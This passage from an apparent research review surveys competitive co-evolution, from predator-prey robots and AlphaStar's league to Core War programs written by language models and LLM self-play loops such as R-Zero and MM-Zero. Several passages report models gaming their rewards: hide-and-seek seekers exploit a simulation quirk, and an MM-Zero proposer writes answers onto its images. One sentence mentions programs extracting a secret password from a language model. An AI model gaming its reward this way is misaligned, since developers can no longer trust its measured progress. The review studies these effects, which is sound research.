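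Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared three kinds of archive with a version of Simione and Nolfi's method, which tests robots against opponents they did not train on. They evolved predator and prey robots ten times with each method, for 75 billion simulation steps per run. They then matched the best robots from all the methods against each other. Predators scored more for catching the prey quickly, and prey scored more for surviving longer.

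| Method | Average score of best predators | Average score of best prey |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive of up to 25,000 opponents, without dominated ones | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Test on held-back opponents, no archive | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Every method produced progress over the whole run, but only testing on held-back opponents produced it in every phase. With the archives, later robots were sometimes worse than earlier ones. The shared archive, unlike the pruned one, was significantly better than the plain hall of fame, probably because separate populations supplied more varied opponents.

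In this experiment the hall-of-fame robots met only opponents drawn at random from the archive. Near the end of a run, about 90% of these opponents dated from before its last tenth, so there may have been little selection pressure to adapt to current rivals. Nolfi and Floreano had warned of this in 1998. The comparison covers only one task, and Nolfi co-invented the winning method, but the gap is large. Even the winners had weaknesses. One generally effective predator spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth.

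### Policy-Space Response Oracles and the AlphaStar league

Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) trains each new strategy against a weighted mixture of earlier ones. It plays all the stored strategies against each other, calculates the equilibrium mixture for that set, and trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture. It then adds the new strategy to the set and repeats the process.

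In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock counts double, an algorithm can start with only rock and repeatedly add the best response to the equilibrium among its current strategies. It first adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so it adds scissors next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against this mixture rock earns 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0, and paper and scissors also break even, so the algorithm has nothing left to add. A learner that trained only against the latest strategy would go from scissors back to rock and keep cycling.

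In larger games, training usually finds only an approximate best response, so the algorithm can miss a strategy that would beat the mixture. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, add that testing can require substantially more computation as the set grows.

DeepMind used a related approach on a much larger scale for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, with each of the three playable races. DeepMind trained a league of agents with different roles. Main agents had to become good all-round players. They played against themselves and stored copies of agents from the league, and more often faced the copies that were harder for them to beat. Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Exploiters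 did not have to play well against everyone, and DeepMind periodically reset them to a network that imitated human players, which helped them find new strategies.

DeepMind also tested the league with parts removed. Main agents became stronger and more robust when the league included exploiters. Agents that trained only by self-play earned a high rating but were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions. Performance fell sharply without human games to learn from, so the league alone does not explain AlphaStar's success.

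### Divergence-driven control

The method that Shi and colleagues propose uses one past opponent, the marker, as a steady reference. A player's fitness is

F = αB + (1 − α)G

where B is the player's score against the marker and G its average score against a sample of current opponents. The weight α is normally 0.9. It falls towards 0.5 for players that beat a target score against the marker but miss it against current opponents. With a target of 0.9 and a typical setting for how sharply the weight falls, a player with B = 1 and G = 0.8 gets a weight of about 0.65, which lowers its fitness from 0.98 to 0.93. This discourages specialising against the marker. In the basic version, the marker can change only after at least a quarter of the players have beaten the target for several generations.

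A controller adjusts the target during the run based on divergence, the rate at which a small cloud of nearby starting points expands. Divergence is zero when the motion preserves the cloud's volume, as it does for cycling learners in zero-sum games, and negative when the cloud shrinks towards a resting point. The real divergence is too hard to calculate, so the controller uses a rough substitute based on the gap between B and G and tries to keep it negative.

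Shi and colleagues ran the method 30 times on each of three versions of rock-paper-scissors, with 3, 100 and 1,000 moves. The table gives the final distance from equilibrium, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | 3 moves | 100 moves | 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and controller | 0.0005 | 0.0043 | 0.0108 |
| Same learner without them | 0.0882 | 0.0122 | 0.0114 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.000005 | 0.0113 | 0.0112 |
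| PSRO | 0.0007 | 0.0117 | 0.0011 |

The new method did best with 100 moves. With three moves, optimistic steps came much closer to equilibrium than it did, and with 1,000 moves PSRO came about ten times closer. In two games that reward players for coordinating, the learner did just as well without the marker and controller. The theory behind the method covers only symmetric games in which the players' interests are strictly opposed.

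Methods meant to keep populations improving can fail even in a very simple game. In a separate test on ordinary rock-paper-scissors, adding a hall of fame to a plain algorithm did not stop the cycling, and a Pareto rule made the population lose diversity and, as a result, stagnate.

### What the methods cost and what none of them guarantees

Testing a population of 200 thoroughly, by matching every pair, takes 19,900 matches. A knockout tournament takes only 199, and *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes how Angeline used one in 1993 to evolve tic-tac-toe players. But half the players in a knockout lose their first match, which provides very little information about them for selection.

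Archives require extra matches. After 1,000 generations, a hall of fame contains 1,000 opponents, and testing 200 players against all of them takes 200,000 matches per generation. Testing each player against a random sample of ten reduces this to 2,000, but then each player has only a 1 percent chance of meeting any particular opponent. If only one stored opponent exposes a weakness, most players with that weakness won't meet it. Many of the other opponents may be so weak that every player beats them, so those matches don't help distinguish between players. Simione and Nolfi add that players can overfit to an archive. Random opponents avoid that problem but never get stronger, so they can't prepare a player for skilled rivals.

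Protecting diversity can also preserve weak players. In the fitness-sharing example, D had the highest fitness despite winning only once. That is useful if opponent 3 represents a real threat, but if no later rival will resemble it, D may take a better player's place. Pareto archives have the same problem, since one unusual win is enough to keep a player.

None of these methods guarantees global progress. A hall of fame can test only the skills needed to beat past opponents, and held-back opponents usually come from the same run, so they may miss the same weaknesses. Reduced virulence and substitution can keep both sides engaged while their strategies merely cycle without improving. PSRO and divergence-driven control aim for equilibrium, which may not require skills that extend beyond the game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players need only choose at random.

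## Do arms races appear among neural networks and programs written by language models?

Arms races among these larger learners have so far been only partial. Simulated predator and prey populations rise and fall in cycles, but these cycles are poor evidence of skill. Agents that play hide-and-seek invent elaborate counter-strategies but learn little that helps them in other tasks. Ability grows most clearly in programs that a language model writes to fight each other, though in that experiment only one side adapts at a time.

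### Predators and prey that learn

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether animals that learn would follow the Lotka-Volterra equations, which predict endless cycles in the numbers of predators and prey. They placed 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a grid of one million cells. A predator starved after 100 steps unless it caught something, while prey multiplied at a fixed rate. Predators could move, turn, and join or leave a hunting group. When several groups closed in on the same prey, the largest group got it and its members shared the reward equally. Larger groups therefore won more often, but each member earned less per catch.

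One small neural network controlled all the predators. Its input was what a predator could see, plus five numbers that identified the predator, and it learned which actions led to food. The prey moved at random and did not adapt, so an arms race was impossible.

The two populations settled into regular cycles much like those in the equations. When prey multiplied at a rate of 0.006 per step, the equations Yang and colleagues fitted to the simulation had a fixed point at roughly 1,600 prey and 18,000 predators. At a rate of 0.01, the fixed point was roughly 1,300 prey and 24,000 predators. Faster breeding by prey supported more predators but not more prey. This is expected from the equations, because the number of prey at the fixed point depends only on how quickly predators die and how much they gain from hunting.

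The predators in the second run had trained at the lower birth rate. While they kept learning, they adjusted to the new conditions and the cycles continued. When Yang and colleagues switched learning off, the predators died out and the prey multiplied without limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prey filled the empty cells, which kept predators from gathering in groups large enough to hunt. They conclude that individual intelligence is the key to the cycles, but the test shows only that predators with an outdated strategy could not cope with a change in their surroundings. It does not show whether trained predators could stop learning and still survive in the conditions they had trained for.

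The largest run had two million predators, but Yang and colleagues kept that number fixed to study cooperation. They alternated between supplying rabbits, which a predator can catch alone, and sheep, which only a group can catch. The share of predators in groups fell almost to zero after each delivery of rabbits and jumped soon after each delivery of sheep.

Three years later, Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020) let both species learn in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem*. They trained 1,000 predators and 1,000 prey on a smaller grid and gave them networks that could remember recent steps. Predators again starved without food, while prey died only when a predator caught them. Yamada and colleagues tried three sets of birth rules and compared trained agents with agents that moved at random.

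| How new animals appear | Agents that move at random | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to each population | Irregular cycles, with prey often close to zero | Regular cycles, or steady numbers after about 10,000 steps |
| Two neighbours mate | Prey keep multiplying, with no cycle | Cycles that shrink over time |
| In proportion, with inherited strength | Attack and resilience rise to about 3.5 | Attack rises to about 5 and resilience to about 5.5 |

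Population cycles therefore do not require intelligence, because crowded prey are easy to catch even by accident and predators starve when prey become scarce. Training made the cycles smaller and more regular under the first set of rules. But even in the same world, whether the populations kept cycling or became steady depended on which set of trained weights the agents used. In the world with mating, Yamada and colleagues added one predator and one prey at every step to prevent extinction, so the survival of both species there is not evidence of skill.

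The third set of rules comes closest to an arms race. Each predator inherited an attack value and each prey a resilience value. An attack reduced the prey's resilience by the attack value, and the prey died when its resilience ran out. Average attack and resilience rose together, much like the two skills in the p − q game. However, the rules never penalized high values, and both averages also rose, more slowly, among agents that moved at random. Learning probably sped up the rise by bringing predators and prey into contact more often.

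Yamada and colleagues also put three kinds of agent into the world with mating: agents that moved at random, trained agents that no longer learned, and trained agents that kept learning. The random movers soon died out in both species. Prey that kept learning then displaced prey that had stopped, while the two kinds of trained predator stayed about equally common. Prey had to keep learning to avoid being displaced, which is consistent with the Red Queen hypothesis, but predators apparently had little left to learn.

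Later studies covered in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) found that learning by predators tends to stabilise the populations, whereas learning by prey often makes them oscillate and sometimes collapse. The review also describes a world where three species hunt each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. When the animals learned where to move, they fled their predators and stayed near their prey, and extinction became rare even when they moved a lot.

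### Strategies in hide-and-seek

Population counts can't show which tactics the animals use. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, followed tactics directly in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a space with walls, and with boxes and ramps that they could push and lock in place. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of a game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team earned points for using the objects.

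The agents learned by self-play, and six strategies appeared over several hundred million games.

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Few |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to jump into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
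| Riding on top of a box to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the spare boxes before building | Hiders | More than 380 million |

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. The seekers then found a quirk in the simulation. An agent could move itself even when it was not touching the ground, so a seeker could use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, hold on to it and slide it across the floor. The hiders learned to lock every box in response, but this was only partly successful. Their reward kept falling after they discovered this defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

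The sequence also depended on the scale of training and the variety of starting conditions. Hiders reached the stage of locking the ramps after 132 million games, or 34 hours of training on a large distributed system. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached that stage. When Baker and colleagues made the starting conditions less varied, fewer stages appeared, and some hiders ended up just running away with a box as a shield.

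Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had gained any general ability by retraining them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with untrained networks and with agents previously rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and moving boxes to marked positions. They did slightly worse than the exploration-trained agents at remembering how many boxes had moved out of sight to each side.

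The remaining task was to build a shelter around an object, which is close to what the hiders had practised for millions of games. Yet the hide-and-seek agents learned it slightly more slowly than untrained networks and ended up no better. Baker and colleagues think the agents reused their way of perceiving the scene but not their skills, which were too closely tied to the original game. Consistent with this, agents from later stages remembered their surroundings better but were no better at handling objects in new tasks. The race therefore produced more elaborate play but only small gains on tasks outside the game. Baker and colleagues expected no further stages in this world because its rules allow only a limited range of strategies.

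### Core War and Digital Red Queen

Programs written by language models offer a richer range of strategies. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, two or more programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to be the last one running. Warriors consist of simple instructions, such as copying a value or jumping to another position, and the computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Unlike the programs in Tierra, warriors can overwrite each other's code as well as their own. A warrior can run several processes at once, and an opponent has to stop all of them to beat it. A process crashes if an opponent writes an instruction called DAT where the process is about to continue. Bombers scatter DAT instructions through the memory, replicators copy themselves to many places, and scanners search for an opponent before attacking.

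Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write warriors for a memory of 8,000 cells. Their algorithm starts with one warrior, searches for a second that beats it, then searches for a third that does well in a battle with the first two, and so on. In a battle among N warriors that can last T steps, the warriors still running split N/T points equally at each step. If two warriors fight and both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one crashes the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by crashing its opponents early. The search maximises this score against the whole group, so a new warrior does not have to beat every earlier one individually.

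Within each round, a method called MAP-Elites preserves diversity. It sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use, with one warrior per cell. The algorithm picks a stored warrior at random, prompts the language model to improve it, tests the result in battle, and adds it to the grid if its cell is empty or holds a weaker warrior. A warrior with one process therefore never competes for a place with one that starts thousands, and a mediocre design can survive long enough to lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors into a single cell, the search produced weaker champions, especially in later rounds.

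A single round is enough to produce good specialists. Kumar and colleagues took 294 warriors written by people and ran a separate 1,000-step search against each. A warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt, without search, beat 1.7 percent of the human warriors on average. Together, the 294 evolved specialists beat 89.1 percent of the human warriors and beat or tied 96.3 percent. These combined figures count a human warrior as beaten if any specialist beat it, including the one trained against it. An individual specialist beat or tied only 27.9 percent on average, so most had learned to exploit one opponent.

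Kumar and colleagues then ran the algorithm for many rounds, starting from 96 different human-written warriors. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beats or ties. Apart from the starting warriors, these programs were not opponents in training, so they test how champions perform against unfamiliar programs. Average generality rose steadily over the rounds. One champion they present as an example beat or tied about 85 percent of the human-written warriors.

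Kumar and colleagues measured cycling by counting groups of three champions with a rock-paper-scissors relationship. They found 77 percent fewer of these groups when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions than when it faced only the latest. Yet generality also rose in the runs that used only the latest champion, so warriors can improve while they cycle, as Funes and Pujals found in their two-number game. The latest-champion runs still had a form of memory, because every search began with all the earlier champions in its grid.

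The rise in generality is good evidence that later warriors were better, but not good evidence that changing opponents caused the improvement. Each round starts from the results of earlier searches, so later champions also result from more searching. A search of the same total length against one fixed opponent would help separate the two causes. The specialists do not provide this comparison because each came from a single round.

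### Why the warriors became more alike

Over the rounds, champions from the 96 different runs also became more alike in behaviour, while their source code stayed about as different as before. Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the 317 human warriors, and its code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model calculates from the text. The embeddings do contain useful information about the programs, since a simple linear model could use them to explain about 44 percent of the variation in generality. Sakana AI, which collaborated on the experiment, compares the result to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats in its plain-language account, *Digital Red Queen*.

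This convergence is weak and shows up only in the statistics of many runs. The trend suggests that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. It also depends on what counts as behaviour. Two warriors that beat most of the same opponents have similar scores even if one wins by bombing and the other by copying itself. Some of the convergence may therefore be another sign that the warriors were becoming more general.

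The language model may also push programs in a common direction. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly change a small program that controlled an agent on a grid, and kept every valid result regardless of quality. Each sequence contained 300 changes. In 87 percent of the sequences, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Ordinary random mutation did not converge comparably. Gurkan and colleagues point out that earlier studies that observed convergence had not separated the effect of selection from the model's own biases. Code in Digital Red Queen stayed varied, which makes the model's biases a less likely explanation for convergence there, but text embeddings do not directly measure program structure. Running the same language model on Core War programs without selection would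 be a better test.

Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run as the rounds went on, partly because of how the algorithm works. Older champions remain as unchanged opponents while new ones are added, so each new champion changes the task less. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth. A slowdown would be likely even if much better strategies remained to be found. Kumar and colleagues expected the slowdown, and found the convergence between separate runs more surprising.

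The frozen opponents also limit how closely Digital Red Queen resembles a natural arms race. Foxes and rabbits adapt to each other, but an old warrior never changes in response to the new one that beats it. The next champion does respond, but the language model writes it only after the previous one is finished. Sakana AI leaves for future work a version in which many agents adapt at the same time.

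### Does a growing set of opponents help in other games?

A later experiment compared a growing set of opponents with a fixed one. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs of 500 to 1,700 lines that played a maritime version of capture the flag, with three players on each side. Their system, Famou, started with four programs written by people, added each new champion to the set of opponents, and gave extra weight to the opponent that was hardest for the champion to beat. They compared it with two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, whose opponents stayed the same. The table shows the average share of games each system won after 400 steps, with all three using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model.

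| System | Against opponents used in training | Against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Famou | 74 percent | 62 percent |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78 percent | 34 percent |
| OpenEvolve | 69 percent | 31 percent |

ShinkaEvolve did best against familiar opponents but lost most of its advantage against new ones, much like the Core War specialists. Famou's programs also used tactics that the four original programs lacked, such as simulating the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 possible directions. One of Famou's programs came first in a competition with physical vehicles and third in the simulated version.

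But Famou differed from the other systems in its testing as well as its opponents. It tested promising programs over 20 games per opponent, because scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests. Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time in runs with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a score that combines wins and winning margins, the complete system reached 0.52, compared with 0.45 with a fixed set of opponents and 0.39 without the longer tests. Each reduced version ran only once, and three runs of the complete system with the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the drop from fixing the opponents could be chance. Li and colleagues also gave all the systems the same number of steps, not the same amount of computing, and the longer tests required many more games. The old champions in Famou also do not change.

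### When both sides keep changing

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes a game in which attackers and defenders both keep learning. When attackers favour flanking, defenders learn to spread out. Attackers then switch to a tandem strategy, and defenders learn to focus. Defenders' survival time falls when attackers find a new strategy and rises again when defenders adapt. The paper calls this pattern a hallmark of an arms race, but it would also appear if both sides were cycling through a few tactics without improving. When one side stops adapting, the other soon stops developing new strategies. This shows that each side's changes drive the other's, which is true of cycling as well as escalation.

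In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), the language model GPT-4o writes programs for both sides of a chase. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, and the evader is slower but can turn at will. GPT-4o is given both programs and the result of their contest, rewrites one, and then does the same for the other. This continues until each side has had 250 programs. The simplest version of the method keeps only the current pair. Another keeps an archive for each side and adds a new program if it is different enough from those already there. Otherwise, the new program replaces the most similar stored one only if it performs better.

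Dharna and colleagues then matched the best programs from each version against each other and against programs written by people. The pursuers were at least as good as the human-written ones, and both the simplest version and the archive version produced evaders that matched the best human-written evader. The strongest pursuers searched through possible future moves, while the strongest evaders predicted where the pursuer was heading and moved away.

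Rivalry may have had little to do with this success. In a control version, the language model rewrote programs without seeing any results and still produced strong pursuers, though its evaders were weaker. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model already knew good solutions from textbooks and published code. In a second game, programs tried to get a secret password from a language model, and attackers written without feedback failed against the harder defences. Feedback therefore seems to matter more when the model doesn't already know a good solution.

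Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) built CodeClash, the largest experiment with simultaneous changes, to compare language models as programmers. Two models each maintain a program for a game such as Core War, poker or a tank battle. In every round, both revise their programs, the programs compete, and both models receive the game records. The models carry over nothing from earlier rounds except what they have written into their own files. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each.

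When the same two models played several tournaments, their programs became less alike with each round, at least in the game where the researchers measured this. So rivalry does not always push programs towards the same solution, although different code can still behave alike. The models responded poorly to defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest-rated model overall, won 71 percent of its rounds, but less than a third of those that came right after a loss. Part of this drop is expected because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. But the records of the models' decisions also suggest poor adaptation, since six of the eight made most of their changes without support from the game records or their own tests.

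Seeing the opponent's program did not help much either. In a separate set of Core War tournaments, each model could read the code its opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99 percent of rounds and won slightly fewer rounds than before. GPT-5 read it in only 13 percent and won more.

To measure models outside these contests, CodeClash also includes a ladder of programs written by people, which a model must beat one by one, from weakest to strongest. GPT-5 mini had the lowest rating of the eight models in Core War tournaments, but it got as far as the 260th of 264 human programs on the ladder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest Core War tournament rating, stopped at the 205th. The ladder lets a model revise its program for one fixed opponent at a time, so it may reward the kind of specialisation that made the single-round Core War warriors brittle. All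 these models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

In all the experiments where language models write the competing programs, the programs change but the models' weights stay the same, so the models are no better at writing the next program after thousands of battles than before the first.

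## Can language models improve by setting tasks for each other?

Language models can improve by setting tasks for each other, but in most experiments the gains come within a few rounds and then level off or reverse. Unlike in the Core War experiments, training here changes the models' weights, so a model that gets better at one round's tasks starts the next round more capable. Mistakes also carry over, and if the models learn only from their own answers, they have no outside source of correction.

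### How R-Zero works

Much of the recent work builds on a system from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*. They start with two copies of one language model, a Challenger (their name for the proposer) and a Solver, and supply no problems or answers. Each round has three stages:

1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger trains for five steps on a reward that is highest when half of the answers agree. The Solver's weights stay fixed during this stage.
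2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. The data gate keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match its label.
3. The Solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. The next round then begins with the updated Solver.

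The Challenger's reward for a question is

r = min(s, 1 − s)

where s is the share of answers that match the most common one. Huang and colleagues use twice this amount, which ranks the questions in the same order.

| Answers that agree | s | Reward | Passes the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 | No |

R-Zero aims for one half because of a theoretical result that puts a lower limit on how much the Solver can still learn from a question. The limit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the Solver's chance of success, so it is highest when p is one half and zero when the Solver always succeeds. But R-Zero uses agreement among the Solver's answers in place of its chance of success, which is unknown. If a question lacks a necessary condition and two answers fit it equally well, the Solver's answers may split evenly between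 them. The Challenger then earns the full reward for a bad question, and the more common answer becomes the label.

The Challenger also loses reward for writing similar questions. The program groups the questions in a batch by shared wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group, so a question whose group makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25.

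### Early gains and later decline

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a Solver with four billion weights. Its score is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks. Another language model, Gemini, judged whether a sample of the labels was correct.

| Solver training steps | Average score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 percent | |
| 15 | 48.1 percent | 71 percent |
| 30 | 48.4 percent | 56 percent |
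| 45 | 49.1 percent | 49 percent |
| 60 | 46.5 percent | 42 percent |

Most of the gain came in the first round. A Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger reached 45.0 percent, so some of the gain did not depend on co-evolution.

The Challenger learned to write harder questions. The Solver from the end of the first round answered 59 percent of that round's questions correctly, but only 47 percent of the third round's. Harder questions also make the majority answers, which serve as the labels, less reliable.

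Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, began to get worse when about 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the larger one performed best when only 49 percent were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on data it generated itself also reduces diversity or amplifies the model's biases. Results were worse when both roles shared one set of weights. That version peaked at 47.3 percent after the first round and fell to 43.9 percent by step 60, and its labels were less accurate from the start. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

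*Absolute Zero* (2025) also uses one model for both roles, but the model sets itself coding tasks, so running a program can show whether an answer is right. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it brought Qwen3-4B to 46.4 percent on the mathematics benchmarks, below R-Zero's peak. The lower score doesn't show that checking answers this way is unhelpful, since R-Zero practised mathematics and Absolute Zero practised code.

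### Questions that only look different

R-Zero's penalty for repetition falls over the rounds, which suggests that the questions are becoming more varied. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, compared the skills that the questions require and found the opposite. Suppose one question concerns 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs, and another concerns 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels. They share few words, but both reduce to

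x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28

R-Zero checks for repetition only within the current batch, so its Challenger, the model that writes the questions, can return to questions from earlier rounds, which is a form of cycling. A model that can already solve a question learns little from a repeat of it. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, it classified 71 percent as repeats at first and 84 percent later.

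R-Diverse changes how the loop measures repetition. A separate language model turns each question into a short program, with generic variables in place of details such as chickens or cars, and the system compares the programs. The system archives questions from all earlier rounds and reduces the Challenger's reward if a new question is too similar to its nearest match or to the archive as a whole. Archived questions also make up 30 percent of the Solver's training set, to keep it from forgetting old skills.

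Li and colleagues ran both systems for five rounds. The scores are averages over the same kinds of mathematics benchmark as before.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero, three rounds | R-Zero, five rounds | R-Diverse, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 percent | 49.1 percent | 42.9 percent | 52.6 percent |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 percent | 54.7 percent | 53.1 percent | 56.5 percent |

The smaller model lost almost all its gains under R-Zero, while both models were still improving in the fifth round under R-Diverse. Removing the archive penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1, and leaving out the archived training questions lowered it by 1.4. R-Diverse gets outside help from the model that writes the programs, but that model gives the Solver no feedback on whether its answers are right.

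The same experiment shows a Red Queen pattern, in which both models improved while the Solver's score on each new set of questions stayed about the same. Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o's answers as the key. In every round, the Solver that the Challenger had trained against answered between 47 and 51 percent correctly. On the first round's questions, the untrained model scored 47.5 percent and the final Solver 60.5 percent. The Challenger's questions also became harder, as the first Solver scored 55 percent on the first round's questions and 41 percent on the fifth's.

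Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that R-Zero's proposer can get stuck as early as the second round. With an 8-billion-weight model in each role, average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 71 to 92 percent between the first two rounds, so most questions were too easy to pass the gate. By the fifth round, only 6.4 percent passed. Measures of repeated wording stayed nearly flat throughout, so they did not detect the problem.

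The remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a new random 15 or 25 percent of the proposer's tokens (words and parts of words) in every batch. The proposer can't settle on one template because some of the template's words may be blocked in the next batch. The table shows the solvers' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | No tokens blocked | 15 percent blocked | 25 percent blocked |
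|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 percent | 38.3 percent | 39.3 percent | 36.5 percent |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 percent | 39.4 percent | 41.1 percent | 43.8 percent |

Blocking 25 percent of tokens helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one. Dineen and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller model's limited ability to find other ways to phrase a question. Dropout also made the proposer's answers slightly less accurate, but so many more questions passed the gate that the number with correct answers doubled, from 163 to 325 per round for the larger model.

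Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions separately from the loop that produced them. They kept only final-round questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, then trained new 4-billion-weight models on them. The model trained on dropout questions averaged 41.3 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 38.2 percent for the model trained on ordinary R-Zero questions, so the dropout questions themselves were better.

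With or without dropout, the 8-billion-weight proposers solved mathematics benchmark problems no better than the untrained model. They learned to write questions that suited the solver, which is a narrower skill than an arms race would require.

### Systems that improve for longer

In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report improvement over more than 250 training steps, compared with 45 for R-Zero's Solver. One 3-billion-weight model acts as Proposer, Solver and Judge, and each step updates it on all three roles. The Judge scores both questions and answers. A third of the Proposer's reward is for difficulty, which is 1 minus the Solver's average score. Rewarding difficulty alone would favour impossible questions, so another third is for the Judge's quality score. The final third is for correct formatting. Only questions with a quality score of at least 0.7 enter the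 question pool.

When the model started from 16 questions it had written itself, its average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 58.5 percent. The average reached 59.9 percent when the pool started with 967 questions from existing datasets, without their answers, and the Proposer used an example from the pool half of the time. Removing the quality filter from this version reduced the average to 56.2 percent. Scores fell by only about one point on benchmarks related to the starting questions, but from 44.0 to 33.1 percent on unrelated ones. Bad questions can therefore do much of their harm in subjects that developers are less likely to check.

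The longer run doesn't prove that a Judge solves R-Zero's problem, because the two systems used different models and benchmarks, and their training steps are not equivalent. Chen and colleagues also reward the Judge only for giving its scores in the right format, so its training does not directly reward accurate verdicts.

*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to questions about images. A Proposer describes a picture and writes an easy and a hard question about it. A Coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a Solver answers the questions. The easy question tests whether the drawing matches the description, and the hard one trains the Solver, with the majority answer as its label. An 8-billion-weight model's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 50.7 percent to 53.0 after one round, 54.1 after three and 54.5 after five, so it was still improving, but considerably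 more slowly.

Two further runs of MM-Zero, each with one safeguard removed, show how such a loop can go wrong. The Proposer normally loses reward if one type of picture takes up more than half of a batch. Without this rule, the average score rose from 50.3 to 51.7 percent in the first round, then fell to 49.4 percent by the third, as more of the pictures were histograms and other types that were easy to draw. In the other run, Li and colleagues removed a limit on the reward the Proposer could get from easy questions. More and more pictures then had the answers written on them, and the score stopped rising at 52.3 percent.

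### What a strict data gate can prevent

R-Zero's gate depends on the Solver's own answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) instead tested a gate based on program execution. They varied the gate separately from the rewards to find out which keeps a loop stable.

Qwen3-4B served as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python program, an input and a predicted output, and the solver had to predict the output too. The strict gate ran each program twice and admitted only those that worked and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in a readable format entered the pool.

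The solver and the proposer could each have one of two rewards. Under one, the solver earned 1 for matching the program's real output. Under the other, it earned the share of its 16 answers that agreed with the answer being scored. The proposer always earned more when the solver failed, which meant not matching the program's real output under one reward and not matching the proposer's claimed output under the other.

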